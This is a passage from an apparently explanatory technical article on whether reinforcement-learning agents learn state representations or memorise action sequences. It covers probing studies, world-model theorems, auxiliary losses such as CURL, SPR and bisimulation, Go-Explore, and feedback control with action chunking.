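| Boxing | 93 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Freeway | 33.5 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Always guessing a variable's most common value scores 0.11 on average. PPO's features did better than that but worse than the untrained network's in 20 of the 22 games. Part of the gap comes from games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never earned any reward to learn from. But even without the three games with an average score of zero, the means are 0.29 for PPO and 0.37 for the untrained network.

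Probes do well on an untrained network's features because random filters scramble the picture without removing much of it. Training on reward evidently removed a good deal of that information, or at least put it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In Pong, the agent won every point, yet the probes could read hardly anything from its features.

The low probe scores fit a lookup policy, but they also fit a very compact state representation, like the single yes-or-no feature in the corridor, so they don't show that the Pong agent had memorised its game. Each probe had to predict a variable's exact value out of 256 possibilities. To return the ball, an agent may need to know only whether the ball is above or below its paddle, which isn't one of the probed variables. Anand and colleagues call the PPO results preliminary and say they need testing on other policies and models. The results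 do show that an agent can get a perfect score without features from which a simple probe can read the state.

### Can reward be enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue nearly the opposite in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception. For instance, an agent that must find food in a complicated world can't do it well without learning to see.

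The CoinRun experiments support a modest version of this claim. Adding levels changed the networks' features, as the diversity hypothesis predicts, while the algorithm and the reward stayed the same. This is consistent with the indifference argument, because new levels put new observations on the agent's path. The two sides differ mainly over how rich the environment must be. Whether an environment is "rich enough" is hard to test, since anyone can explain a network that memorises by saying that its environment was too simple.

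Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the requirement precise. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of the three. Their theorem assumes that

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other
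- the agent observes the full state, receives a goal as an input, and chooses its actions without randomness
- for every goal made of up to n successive subgoals, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Anyone who can set the agent's goals and watch its actions can then work out each P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.07 if the agent can handle 101 subgoals and 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. The proof uses only a small selection of these goals, so the agent doesn't need to be good at every one.

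The method estimates P, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, by giving the agent a choice between two goals. It can press the first button and then land in s′ at most k times in 100 tries of a in s, or press the second button and then land in s′ more than k times. A good agent chooses the more likely outcome, so if P is 0.7, it switches from the second button to the first when k reaches about 70. The switching point therefore reveals P. The agent's first press depends on what it expects to happen, so its behaviour must contain information about P.

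Determinism makes the model easier to extract. If nothing is random, every transition probability P is 0 or 1, and the bound on the error is zero. Only one of the two outcomes is possible, so an agent with any chance of success must choose it. An agent that has to reach many goals must therefore still learn the rules of a deterministic environment.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as agents learned to handle longer goals.

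*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that don't see the full state and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. For agents that act partly at random, the estimate is less accurate and δ must be below one half. Another version of the result requires the agent to master far fewer goals.

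*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can extract the probabilities from the agent's behaviour, but they don't claim that the agent uses them to plan, or that its features represent them in a readable form. Anand and colleagues' probes could therefore fail on an agent that meets the theorem's conditions.

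The theorem doesn't cover an agent with one fixed task, because nobody can offer it these choices. For example, a second corridor might be identical to the first except that switching lanes in cell 5 of the lower lane sends the agent back to the start. The best list of actions never makes that move, so the same list is optimal in both corridors, earns 3 points in each, and can't be used to tell them apart. A network that plays the list may represent what the move does, but perfect play doesn't require it. Richens and colleagues prove something similar for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from its policy.

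They make a related criticism of the good regulator theorem, an older result that people often cite as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. They point out that the theorem shows only that, under certain strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. The policy could still choose the same action in every state, as an agent does when it holds "up" throughout Freeway.

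An agent with more goals has to deal with more of its environment. If the corridor agent sometimes had to return to the start as quickly as possible, its move in cell 5 would matter, and the two corridors would require different behaviour. Adding levels has a similar effect, but it changes the environment while the goal stays the same. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Richens and colleagues cite this proof and show that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged environment.

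## Do extra learning signals produce better state representations?

Extra learning signals can make a network encode more of the state, but most of the reported gains are in how fast an agent learns its training task. A network can satisfy several popular signals with features that only recognise familiar screens, and in some comparisons small random shifts of the image help just as much. One method, which uses fixed action sequences as labels, provably recovers the state in almost deterministic environments.

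An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective added to the reward objective. Training minimises

L = L_reward + λ × L_auxiliary,

where λ sets the weight of the extra objective. Both losses adjust the same image-processing layers, called the encoder, and the policy uses the resulting features. Unlike reward, an auxiliary loss can supply a signal at every step, even before the agent has scored a point.

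The losses differ in which information the features can leave out. Suppose an agent plays Pong with footage of moving cars behind the ball and paddles. The cars don't affect the game.

### Rebuilding the picture

An autoencoder uses one network to compress the screen into a short list of features and a second to rebuild the screen from that list. The loss is the average error over all pixels, so the features can leave out only what adds little to it. This suits Pong on a black background well, because little changes except the ball, the paddles and the score.

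With traffic in the background, the reconstruction loss gives more weight to the cars than to the ball. If the ball covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 image, a network that reproduces everything except the ball still gets 99.94% of the pixels right. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that an autoencoder memorises highly variable noise in preference to less variable information that the task requires.

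Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, tested this on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. SLAC, a method that relies on reconstruction, generally did best on plain backgrounds but lost that lead when the researchers put natural video behind the robot.

### Telling screens apart

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, used a contrastive loss, which trains an encoder to match two versions of the same observation. CURL cuts two random 84 by 84 crops from the same stack of 100 by 100 images. The encoder turns one crop into features q, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other into features k₊. Other stacks in the training batch supply features that should not match. The loss is

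−log [exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)],

where W is a learned matrix and the sum runs over every candidate, including the right one. The loss is small if q matches its own partner much better than it matches the others.

The features can leave out the crop's exact position and anything else that doesn't help tell the stacks apart. Picking one stack out of 512 takes only 9 bits, and the traffic easily provides them because each stack shows different cars. The contrastive loss could therefore be close to zero when the features don't encode the ball. Even on a black background, the loss requires only features that identify a particular moment, which is all a lookup policy needs. Only the reward loss can push the features to encode the ball in a more useful way.

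CURL nonetheless produced large gains. The table gives scores out of 1,000 after 500,000 steps on four control tasks. SAC, the algorithm CURL builds on, appears twice, once with images as input and once with the simulator's true state. Dreamer learns a world model, which predicts what will happen, and uses those predictions to choose or practise its actions.

| Task | SAC with images | CURL | Dreamer | SAC with true state |
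|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 42 | 902 | 897 | 948 |
| Finger, spin | 179 | 926 | 796 | 923 |
| Reacher, easy | 145 | 929 | 793 | 923 |
| Cheetah, run | 197 | 518 | 570 | 795 |

CURL came close to SAC with the true state on three of these tasks. But plain SAC had neither the contrastive loss nor the random crops, so comparing it with CURL doesn't show which of the two improved the results.

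The gains on Atari were smaller. After 100,000 steps per game, CURL's median score across 26 games was 17.5% of the way from random play to human play, compared with 16.1% for the version of Rainbow it extends. SimPLe, a world-model agent that learns to predict the game's pixels, had a lower median of 14.4% but a higher mean, 44.3% against CURL's 38.1%. In Pong, SimPLe averaged 12.8 points while CURL averaged −16.5. Predicting pixels may work well in Pong because the ball is one of the few things that move. If a video of traffic played in the background, the same model would have to predict the cars too.

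### Predicting the network's own features

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, avoided pixels altogether. Their method, SPR, encodes the current screen and then predicts the features of the next five screens from the actions the agent took. The loss is

−Σ cos(predicted features, actual features),

summed over the five steps. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction.

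The features don't need to reconstruct the screen, so they can omit whatever is hard to predict, such as a sudden cut in the footage. They may still track cars that move smoothly, because those are predictable and the loss doesn't penalise tracking them. The loss also has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every screen the same features and every prediction is right. SPR guards against this by preventing gradient descent from adjusting the targets, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that how the targets were computed had a large effect on performance.

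A less obvious way to satisfy SPR's loss, and one that matters more for memorisation, is to encode only the number of steps since the game began. Step 41 follows step 40 whatever the agent does, so the network can predict these features perfectly without representing the ball.

SPR's results are still good evidence that an auxiliary loss can help. On the same 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps each, its median score was 41.5% of the way from random to human play. This was a relative improvement of 55% over the previous best, DrQ, which shifts the images randomly but has no auxiliary loss. SPR used the same kinds of image changes and beat DrQ on 23 games. Schwarzer and colleagues also checked that their other changes to the algorithm weren't responsible, so much of the gain probably came from predicting features. But the agents were tested on the same games they trained on, so the gain is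 in learning speed.

### Predicting rewards and controlling pixels

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, which adds tasks that are closer to what the agent has to do. In one of these, pixel control, the program divides the screen into a grid and learns which actions would change the pixels in each cell the most. The agent never carries out these actions for their own sake, and the task only shapes the features it shares with the main policy.

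In ordinary Pong, a network can't predict how to change the cells near its paddle without encoding where the paddle is and how the joystick moves it. The features can omit anything that stays still. With traffic behind the game, pixels change all over the screen whatever the agent does, and the network has to predict those changes for its estimates to be accurate. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that pixel control biases the features towards whatever changes pixel intensity the most, which here would be the cars.

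UNREAL's second task is to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are often rare, so the training program selects examples so that half the sequences lead to one. For this task, the features don't need to encode the traffic unless it predicts the reward. If the same footage played in every game and a red lorry always appeared just before a lost point, the network could predict the loss by recognising the lorry. The task also covers only the next step, so the network doesn't need to represent where a distant ball is going.

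UNREAL's main test was Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D tasks. UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C without the extra learning tasks, and learned about ten times faster. It also beat A3C with a reconstruction loss. Some Labyrinth tasks generate new mazes, so UNREAL can't have done well in those by memorising one route. But the average over all tasks doesn't show how much of the gain came from new mazes.

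### Matching states by future reward

Bisimulation deals with the traffic more directly. It treats two states as equivalent if every sequence of actions would bring the same rewards from both. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues turned this into a loss called deep bisimulation for control, or DBC. For two screens i and j, it trains the encoder so that the distance between their features equals

|rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ × W(next features of i, next features of j).

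Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards the agent received, γ is the discount factor, and W measures how far apart the predicted next features are.

If two Pong screens differ only in their traffic, the rewards and the relevant future are the same, so the target distance between their features is zero. If the agent is about to lose a point in one screen but not the other, the difference in the next reward pushes the features apart.

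DBC learned about equally well with plain backgrounds and simple distractions, and substantially better than the other methods with natural video. An agent trained with coloured circles drifting behind the robot could still control it when natural video replaced them, and an encoder trained for walking produced features good enough for new policies to learn standing and running. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that transfer to a new task should work if the new reward depends only on parts of the state that the original reward depended on. They note that features learned for walking wouldn't help a robot to pick up objects, because the encoder would have learned to ignore the objects.

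In a simulated driving task with clouds, shadows and buildings, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method. DeepMDP had gentler crashes, though, and each method had only three training runs.

DBC's reliance on reward is also its main weakness. Until the agent earns a reward, giving every screen the same features brings the loss to zero, so the loss doesn't help the agent find its first reward.

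DBC can also merge screens that require opposite actions. Suppose the ball is above the paddle in one screen and below it in the other, and the agent returns it both times. The rewards and the rest of the rally could then be the same, so the target distance would be zero. The original metric avoids this by comparing each action's effects in both states and taking the largest difference. DBC compares only the actions the agent took, because the maximum over all actions is impractical to compute from images.

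Researchers are still revising the method. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the conventional metric can't represent some distinct situations because it defines the reward difference imprecisely. They also object to its fixed weighting of present rewards against future states, because the best balance varies between tasks and during training. Their version compares pairs of states and actions and adapts the weighting. They report good results on two sets of simulated control tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World.

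### How much of the gain comes from shifting the image

CURL's random crops are a form of image augmentation, which alters training images in ways that shouldn't change the right action. For example, the agent should usually act the same if the whole picture moves a few pixels to the left. A network trained on many shifted copies therefore can't rely on exact pixel positions. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, later experiments with a method called RAD suggested that most of CURL's benefit came from the crops.

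Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) tested this more widely in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They added many auxiliary losses to SAC and trained each agent ten times on six control tasks, for 100,000 steps per run. None of the existing losses beat RAD or DrQ, which use only augmentation. Of 19 methods with an auxiliary loss, 11 failed to improve on SAC with ordinary random crops. A few did worse than SAC with no augmentation.

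The researchers then ran an automated search for the best weighted combination of losses. The best one it found slightly outperformed RAD but not DrQ. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, SAC learned nothing useful without augmentation. With random crops alone, SAC did better than both CURL and a combination of losses from the search.

The results on Atari were different. Across seven games, with 20 runs per game, augmentation lowered the overall score. Image reconstruction, which hadn't stood out on the control tasks, was the only auxiliary loss that clearly improved on the basic algorithm. This fits the idea that reconstruction is useful when most of what's on the screen is relevant, although Li and colleagues don't offer that explanation. They took their augmentations from CURL, so other kinds might have worked better on Atari.

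These results show that researchers can't attribute a gain to an auxiliary loss unless the baseline uses the same augmentation, but they don't show that auxiliary losses are useless. SPR outperformed DrQ, a baseline with the same augmentation. SPR also predicts five steps ahead, whereas the prediction losses that Li and colleagues built covered only one.

Augmentation doesn't solve the traffic problem either. A random crop moves the ball and the cars together, so the network can't learn from it which of them matters.

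### Predicting the action

An inverse model predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it. In Pong with traffic, the joystick moves the paddle but not the cars, so features that encode the cars don't improve the prediction. Unlike bisimulation, the inverse model doesn't need a reward.

The simplest version uses two consecutive observations and can discard too much. For example, an agent might move between four rooms arranged in a square, each with a window through which it sees traffic. The agent starts in the top left room and can move right or down. If a wall blocks the way, it stays where it is.

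Suppose the agent is about to make its second move. If it starts in the top right room and stays there, it must have pressed right. If it starts in the bottom left room and stays there, it must have pressed down. The room before the move is enough to tell these cases apart, so a one-step model can give both final rooms the same features and still predict every action. Efroni and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever two states can't be reached from the same previous state. Their analysis allows the encoder to differ between time steps.

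### Using action sequences as labels

Efroni and colleagues solve this by predicting the whole action sequence, which they call a path, from the final picture. Their algorithm is called Predictive Path Elimination, or PPE. In the four rooms, it works as follows:

1. Play "right" or "down" at random from the start, and store the final picture with the name of the path. Train a classifier to name the path from the picture. The two paths lead to different rooms, so keep both.
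2. Extend each path by each action. This gives four paths of two moves. Play them equally often and train a new classifier.
3. Compare the probabilities the classifier gives to each pair of paths. If they are nearly the same for every picture, the two paths lead to the same room, so delete one of them.
4. Extend the remaining paths by another move and repeat.

After two moves, an ideal classifier gives these probabilities:

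| Room in the final picture | Right, right | Right, down | Down, right | Down, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

PPE averages the difference between two columns over all the pictures it collected. "Right, down" and "down, right" have a difference of 0, so PPE deletes the second. Every other pair has a difference of 0.5, well above the deletion threshold of about 0.16 for four paths. Three paths remain, one for each room the agent can be in after two moves.

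The classifier now works as a state decoder. Given a picture of the bottom right room with cars that were not in its training data, it splits its prediction between "right, down" and "down, right". PPE always breaks such ties by choosing the first path in its list, so "right, down" becomes the room's name. The deletions also show which moves connect which rooms, and the algorithm can use this map to plan for any reward that depends on the room.

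The traffic drops out of the calculation because the agent chooses its path without looking. Let v be a path, x the final picture, s the room it shows and c the traffic. Then

P(x | v) = P(x | s, c) × P(s | v) × P(c).

The first and last factors are the same for every path, so they cancel when the classifier compares paths:

P(v | x) = P(s | v) / Σ P(s | v′),

where the sum runs over all the paths PPE played. This works only for open-loop policies. If the agent went right whenever it saw a red car, a red car in the final picture could give away the path, and the classifier would have a reason to encode the traffic. The fixed sequences that let an agent succeed without learning the state are therefore exactly what PPE needs to teach it.

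### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds under four main conditions:

- The part of the state that the agent can influence has finitely many values, and everything else changes independently of it and of the agent's actions.
- A single picture is enough to identify the state.
- The classifier is flexible enough to represent the ideal probabilities.
- The starting state and the effects of actions are almost deterministic.

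With S states and episodes of H steps, the last condition allows the transition probabilities to differ from a deterministic environment's by at most 1/(4SH) in total. For the four rooms and three time steps, a move can go wrong at most about 1% of the time. Sticky actions at the usual setting of 25% would far exceed this limit.

With A actions, the number of episodes PPE needs grows roughly in proportion to S²A²H. It doesn't depend directly on image size or the number of possible backgrounds. This is possible because PPE deletes duplicate paths, so it never has to compare more than S × A paths at once, however long the episode.

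Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock", in which the agent must choose the right one of ten actions at every step to earn the full reward. A smaller reward elsewhere can mislead it, and each observation contains irrelevant bits that change slowly. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO failed even with 5 steps, as did a contrastive method, a one-step inverse model and a bisimulation method. PPO with an exploration bonus solved the 5-step and 10-step locks but not the 20-step one.

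The lock tests exploration as much as representation, since an agent can open it with one fixed list of actions. Efroni and colleagues therefore also used a shorter version of the lock to measure how well the features identified the state. The contrastive method did well without the irrelevant bits, but its accuracy fell sharply when they were included. PPE was accurate in both cases.

In a 7 by 7 grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, PPE compared roughly 200,000 pairs of paths. With 200,000 episodes per time step, it never merged two paths that led to different states, and the agent could plan a route with the best possible return. That is a lot of data for a small grid, and collecting as much on a real robot would be impractical.

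### When memory brings the shortcut back

In games such as Pong, where a single frame doesn't determine the state, the encoder has to combine several frames. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (Wu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) adapts multi-step inverse models to this case. These models predict the agent's first action from the current observation and one k steps later. Earlier work proved that using a range of values for k recovers the state when the agent's part of the environment is deterministic.

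An obvious extension, giving the encoder the whole history up to each of the two moments, lets the network memorise the actions it is meant to predict. The later history includes the frames just before and after the action, so the network can work out the action from them, store it and retrieve it when needed. If the history also includes past actions, the network can copy the answer and predict perfectly without encoding anything about the state. Wu and colleagues call this the "action recorder" problem. The network can satisfy the loss by memorising actions, even though the loss was meant to prevent memorised action sequences.

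Their solution uses two encoders. One receives a few frames up to the present, and the other receives a few frames starting k steps later. Neither receives the frames or actions in between, so the model can't read the answer directly from its input. After training, the agent uses only the first encoder, because future frames aren't available during play. Wu and colleagues prove that this method recovers the relevant state if each short sequence of frames, together with its actions, is enough to identify that state. The proof again assumes that the agent's part of the environment is deterministic.

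### Faster learning or new levels?

Most of the evidence concerns faster learning. CURL, SPR and the comparison by Li and colleagues all scored agents on the tasks they had trained on. An auxiliary loss trains on the same screens that the agent collects for its reward loss. If an obstacle never moves in those screens, few of these losses train the network to encode the obstacle's position separately.

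Some losses help when only the background changes. DBC still worked with new background videos, and PPE's decoder should ignore traffic it hasn't seen. A new layout is harder because PPE identifies a room by the path that leads to it. If the walls move, "right, down" may lead somewhere else, so the agent would have to learn the new level from the start.

Auxiliary losses can improve performance on new levels. The best evidence is from DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus's method, which trains the policy network to predict advantages as an extra task. DAAC did much better than PPO on new Procgen levels, though part of the gain came from keeping value prediction out of the policy network. But for most of the auxiliary losses described here, researchers have shown only that agents learn familiar tasks faster or cope better with irrelevant backgrounds.

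## Can a memorised sequence be turned into a policy that copes with randomness?

A memorised sequence can be a good starting point for a policy that copes with randomness, but the policy also needs a way to react when events depart from the sequence. The algorithm Go-Explore first finds a high-scoring list of actions in a deterministic game, then trains a network to match that score when the game is random. Control engineers add a simple rule that corrects deviations from a plan. Many robots carry out a few actions at a time without taking new sensor readings in between.

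### How Go-Explore finds a sequence

Go-Explore's main test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player searches underground chambers for keys and treasure. To get the first key, the player must climb down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Pitfall is harder. It has 32 treasures scattered over 255 rooms, and so many actions lose points that most algorithms learn to stay near the start.

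Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argue that ordinary agents fail at such games partly because they explore on the way back to a promising place. If each action has a 5% chance of going wrong, an agent completes a precise route of 100 actions only 0.6% of the time. Go-Explore therefore returns first and explores afterwards:

1. Choose a stored game state, with a preference for those that it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
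2. Restore the emulator to that state.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Shrink each new screen to an 11 by 8 image in eight shades of grey. If the image is new, store the game state and the list of actions that led to it. If it is already in the store, keep whichever list scores more, or the shorter one if the scores are equal.

This exploration phase uses no neural network. Like the Brute, it produces a fixed list of actions, but unlike the Brute, it treats similar screens as one place. Replaying the stored list would also take the game back to the chosen state, but restoring the emulator is faster. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) reports that restoring it cut the time to solve the first level by a factor of 45.

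In a second version, the researchers replaced the shrunken images with what they call domain knowledge, which is facts about the game such as the player's position, the room and the keys collected. This knowledge guides only the search, and the final network still plays from pixels.

The search also works in other games. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), it found lists of actions that beat the average human score in all 55 Atari games tested. The lists also beat the best learning algorithms in 85.5% of the games, although each list only had to work in a deterministic game, while the algorithms had to cope with sticky actions.

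### Learning the game backwards

Go-Explore's second phase, robustification, uses a method that Salimans and Chen developed for human demonstrations. The agent starts just before the end of the recorded game and practises with PPO. Once at least 20% of its attempts score as well as the rest of the recording did, the starting point moves back a little. This continues until the agent can play from the beginning.

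Salimans and Chen illustrate the benefit with an agent walking along a cliff. At each of N positions, one action leads forward and the other leads over the edge, and only the far end gives a reward. With 20 positions, random play from the start succeeds about once in a million attempts. An agent that starts one step from the end needs only one correct action, and it can learn each earlier step once it knows the later ones. The number of practice steps then grows roughly with N² instead of 2ᴺ, so a few hundred may be enough for 20 positions.

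The agent is rewarded only for its score, so it doesn't have to copy the recorded actions. Salimans and Chen recorded a game worth 71,500 points, and their agent reached 74,500 by collecting extra diamonds. But its average fell to about 10,000 when they tested it with sticky actions, and to 8,400 when 1% of its actions were random. Adding up to 30 idle steps at the start made little difference. The network took the screen as input, but it still depended heavily on the timing of its actions.

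Go-Explore's first networks had a similar weakness. They had trained with random idle steps (no-ops) but not with sticky actions. Stanley and Clune tested them with sticky actions, then added sticky actions to the robustification phase and reported new results.

| Version | Trained and tested with no-ops | Same networks tested with sticky actions | Trained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
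| Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, domain knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The post lists the two Montezuma's Revenge scores in the middle column in the opposite order. This is almost certainly a mistake, because that order would mean the version without domain knowledge doubled its score in the harder test.

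Sticky actions reduced the original networks' scores by 45% to about 80% or more. Training with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the loss in two cases and about half in the third. These comparisons are direct evidence that robustness came from the randomness in the second phase, and that learning from a good sequence wasn't enough by itself.

Later versions scored higher. The 2019 paper used both sticky actions and no-ops in its tests, while the 2021 paper used sticky actions.

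| Version | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | 43,763 | 43,791 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 666,474 | over 1.7 million |
| Pitfall, no domain knowledge | no reward found | 6,954 |
| Pitfall, domain knowledge | 59,494 | 102,571 |

For comparison, the best earlier scores that the 2021 paper accepts are 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall.

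### What robustification adds, and where it fails

The networks learned more than the sequences they started from. In 2019, the recordings for the domain-knowledge version of Montezuma's Revenge ended at level 3, but the networks trained on them completed 49.7 levels on average. Later levels are almost identical to level 3 except for the displayed score and the timing of hazards. The networks could therefore cope with new timings and scores, where a fixed list of actions or a policy that relied on the scoreboard would fail. The rooms were familiar, so this result doesn't show how the networks would do with a new layout.

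Robustification also needed a lot of training and was unreliable. For Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, it took an average of 4.35 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for the search. Only 40% of attempts succeeded when the agent learned from a single recording, but all five attempts succeeded when Ecoffet and colleagues gave it ten.

In Pitfall, the researchers couldn't turn the full-length sequences into robust policies, so they used shorter ones. They suspect the cause was rooms that look the same but require different actions. The network had some memory, but backward training placed it in the middle of a game without showing it how it had got there. In Gravitar, robustification succeeded only partly. The search found sequences worth 13,385 points on average, but the final networks scored 7,588.

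### Is it fair to train without randomness?

The main objection to Go-Explore is that its search needs an environment that can be reset to an earlier state or that responds identically to repeated actions. In the real world, a robot can't restore a broken cup, or count on the same result when it repeats a list of movements. Most of the algorithms that Go-Explore outscored had also trained with randomness throughout, so the comparison was uneven.

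Stanley and Clune reply that there are two kinds of problem. In the first, the final policy must work reliably, and we have a simulator to train it in. The simulator is only a tool, so it can be made deterministic. In the second, the agent has to learn in the world itself, where it can't avoid randomness from the start. They propose separate benchmarks for the two and accept that, at the time, another algorithm held the record for Montezuma's Revenge with randomness in training.

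This is a good defence of the method, since engineers already train many robots in simulators. But it also limits the achievement, because the original scores show only that Go-Explore can solve a game it can save and restore, not that it can learn one it has to play straight through.

The 2021 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues addresses the harder problem with a version that restores no saved states. A network receives a stored place as its goal and learns to travel there while sticky actions are on. Because distant goals are hard to reach, the network follows the stored route in stages. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the next place on the route, and can skip ahead if it reaches one of the nine places after that.

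With domain knowledge, this version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. Both scores beat those of the average human and the earlier algorithms, so Go-Explore's basic idea doesn't depend on determinism. Restoring still seems to help a great deal, since the version that used it scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and 5 times as much on Pitfall. The two versions trained and ended their episodes differently, though, so restoring may not explain the whole gap. But exploring with the learned policy found over four times as many new places as taking random actions did.

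### A plan with corrections

Control engineers often keep the planned sequence and add feedback. Suppose a cart should move 1 metre along a track at every step. Its position follows the equation used earlier for a simplified walking robot, with a random push wₜ added:

xₜ₊₁ = λxₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

For the cart, λ is 1. The plan contains an action ūₜ for each step and the position x̄ₜ where the cart should then be. The corrected controller takes the action

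uₜ = ūₜ − K(xₜ − x̄ₜ).

If the cart is behind the plan, it moves a little further than planned, and if it is ahead, it moves less. The constant K sets the strength of the correction. Writing eₜ for the deviation xₜ − x̄ₜ and subtracting the plan from the actual motion gives

- eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + wₜ for the plan alone
- eₜ₊₁ = (λ − K)eₜ + wₜ for the plan with corrections.

If a single push moves the cart 0.4 metres too far, the plan alone leaves it 0.4 metres ahead for the rest of the journey. With K = 0.5, the deviation shrinks to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 metres over the next three steps.

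The difference grows if the pushes continue. Suppose each one has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Under the plan alone, the pushes add up, and after 50 steps the cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. With corrections, the standard deviation settles at 0.12 metres however long the journey lasts. In an unstable system with λ = 1.1, it would reach about 26 metres after 50 steps under the plan alone, while corrections with K = 0.6 would again keep it at 0.12 metres.

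The joint controllers that kept the sine-wave robots close to their rhythm work on the same principle. But feedback that is too strong makes deviations grow. With λ = 1 and K = 2.5, a deviation of 0.4 metres becomes −0.6, then 0.9.

This solution needs far less training than Go-Explore because the engineer already knows which number to measure and how an action changes it. In an Atari game, subtracting the planned screen from the actual one doesn't reveal how to move the joystick, so the network has to learn both what to look for and how to respond during robustification. The correction rule also works only while the plan is still good. If someone puts a barrier across the track, the rule will keep pushing the cart towards its planned position on the other side.

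Stanley and Clune name an earlier method, Guided Policy Search, as a precedent for finding a solution first and making it robust afterwards. However, that method requires a measure of success that changes smoothly with the agent's behaviour, which Atari's sparse rewards don't provide.

### Committing to a few actions at a time

Action chunking falls between a full memorised sequence and feedback at every step. The policy receives one observation, outputs a block of h actions, and receives its next observation after all h have been carried out. Roboticists first used chunking for policies that imitate demonstrations, and researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning.

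The cart example shows how longer blocks increase the error. Suppose the controller cancels the whole deviation with the first action of each block, then follows the plan until the block ends. The table gives the standard deviation of the error, in metres, at the end of a block.

| Actions per block | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
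| 10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 26 |

Long blocks of actions do little harm if deviations die out by themselves, but if they grow, a block of 10 may be acceptable and a block of 50 disastrous.

Longer blocks can nevertheless make learning easier. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, introduced Q-chunking, which estimates the value of a whole block:

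Q(sₜ, block) ← rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + γʰQ(sₜ₊ₕ, next block).

An update that covers h actions carries information about a reward back h steps. A reward 100 steps away takes at least 100 successive updates to affect the first estimate if each update covers one action, but only 20 if each covers a block of five.

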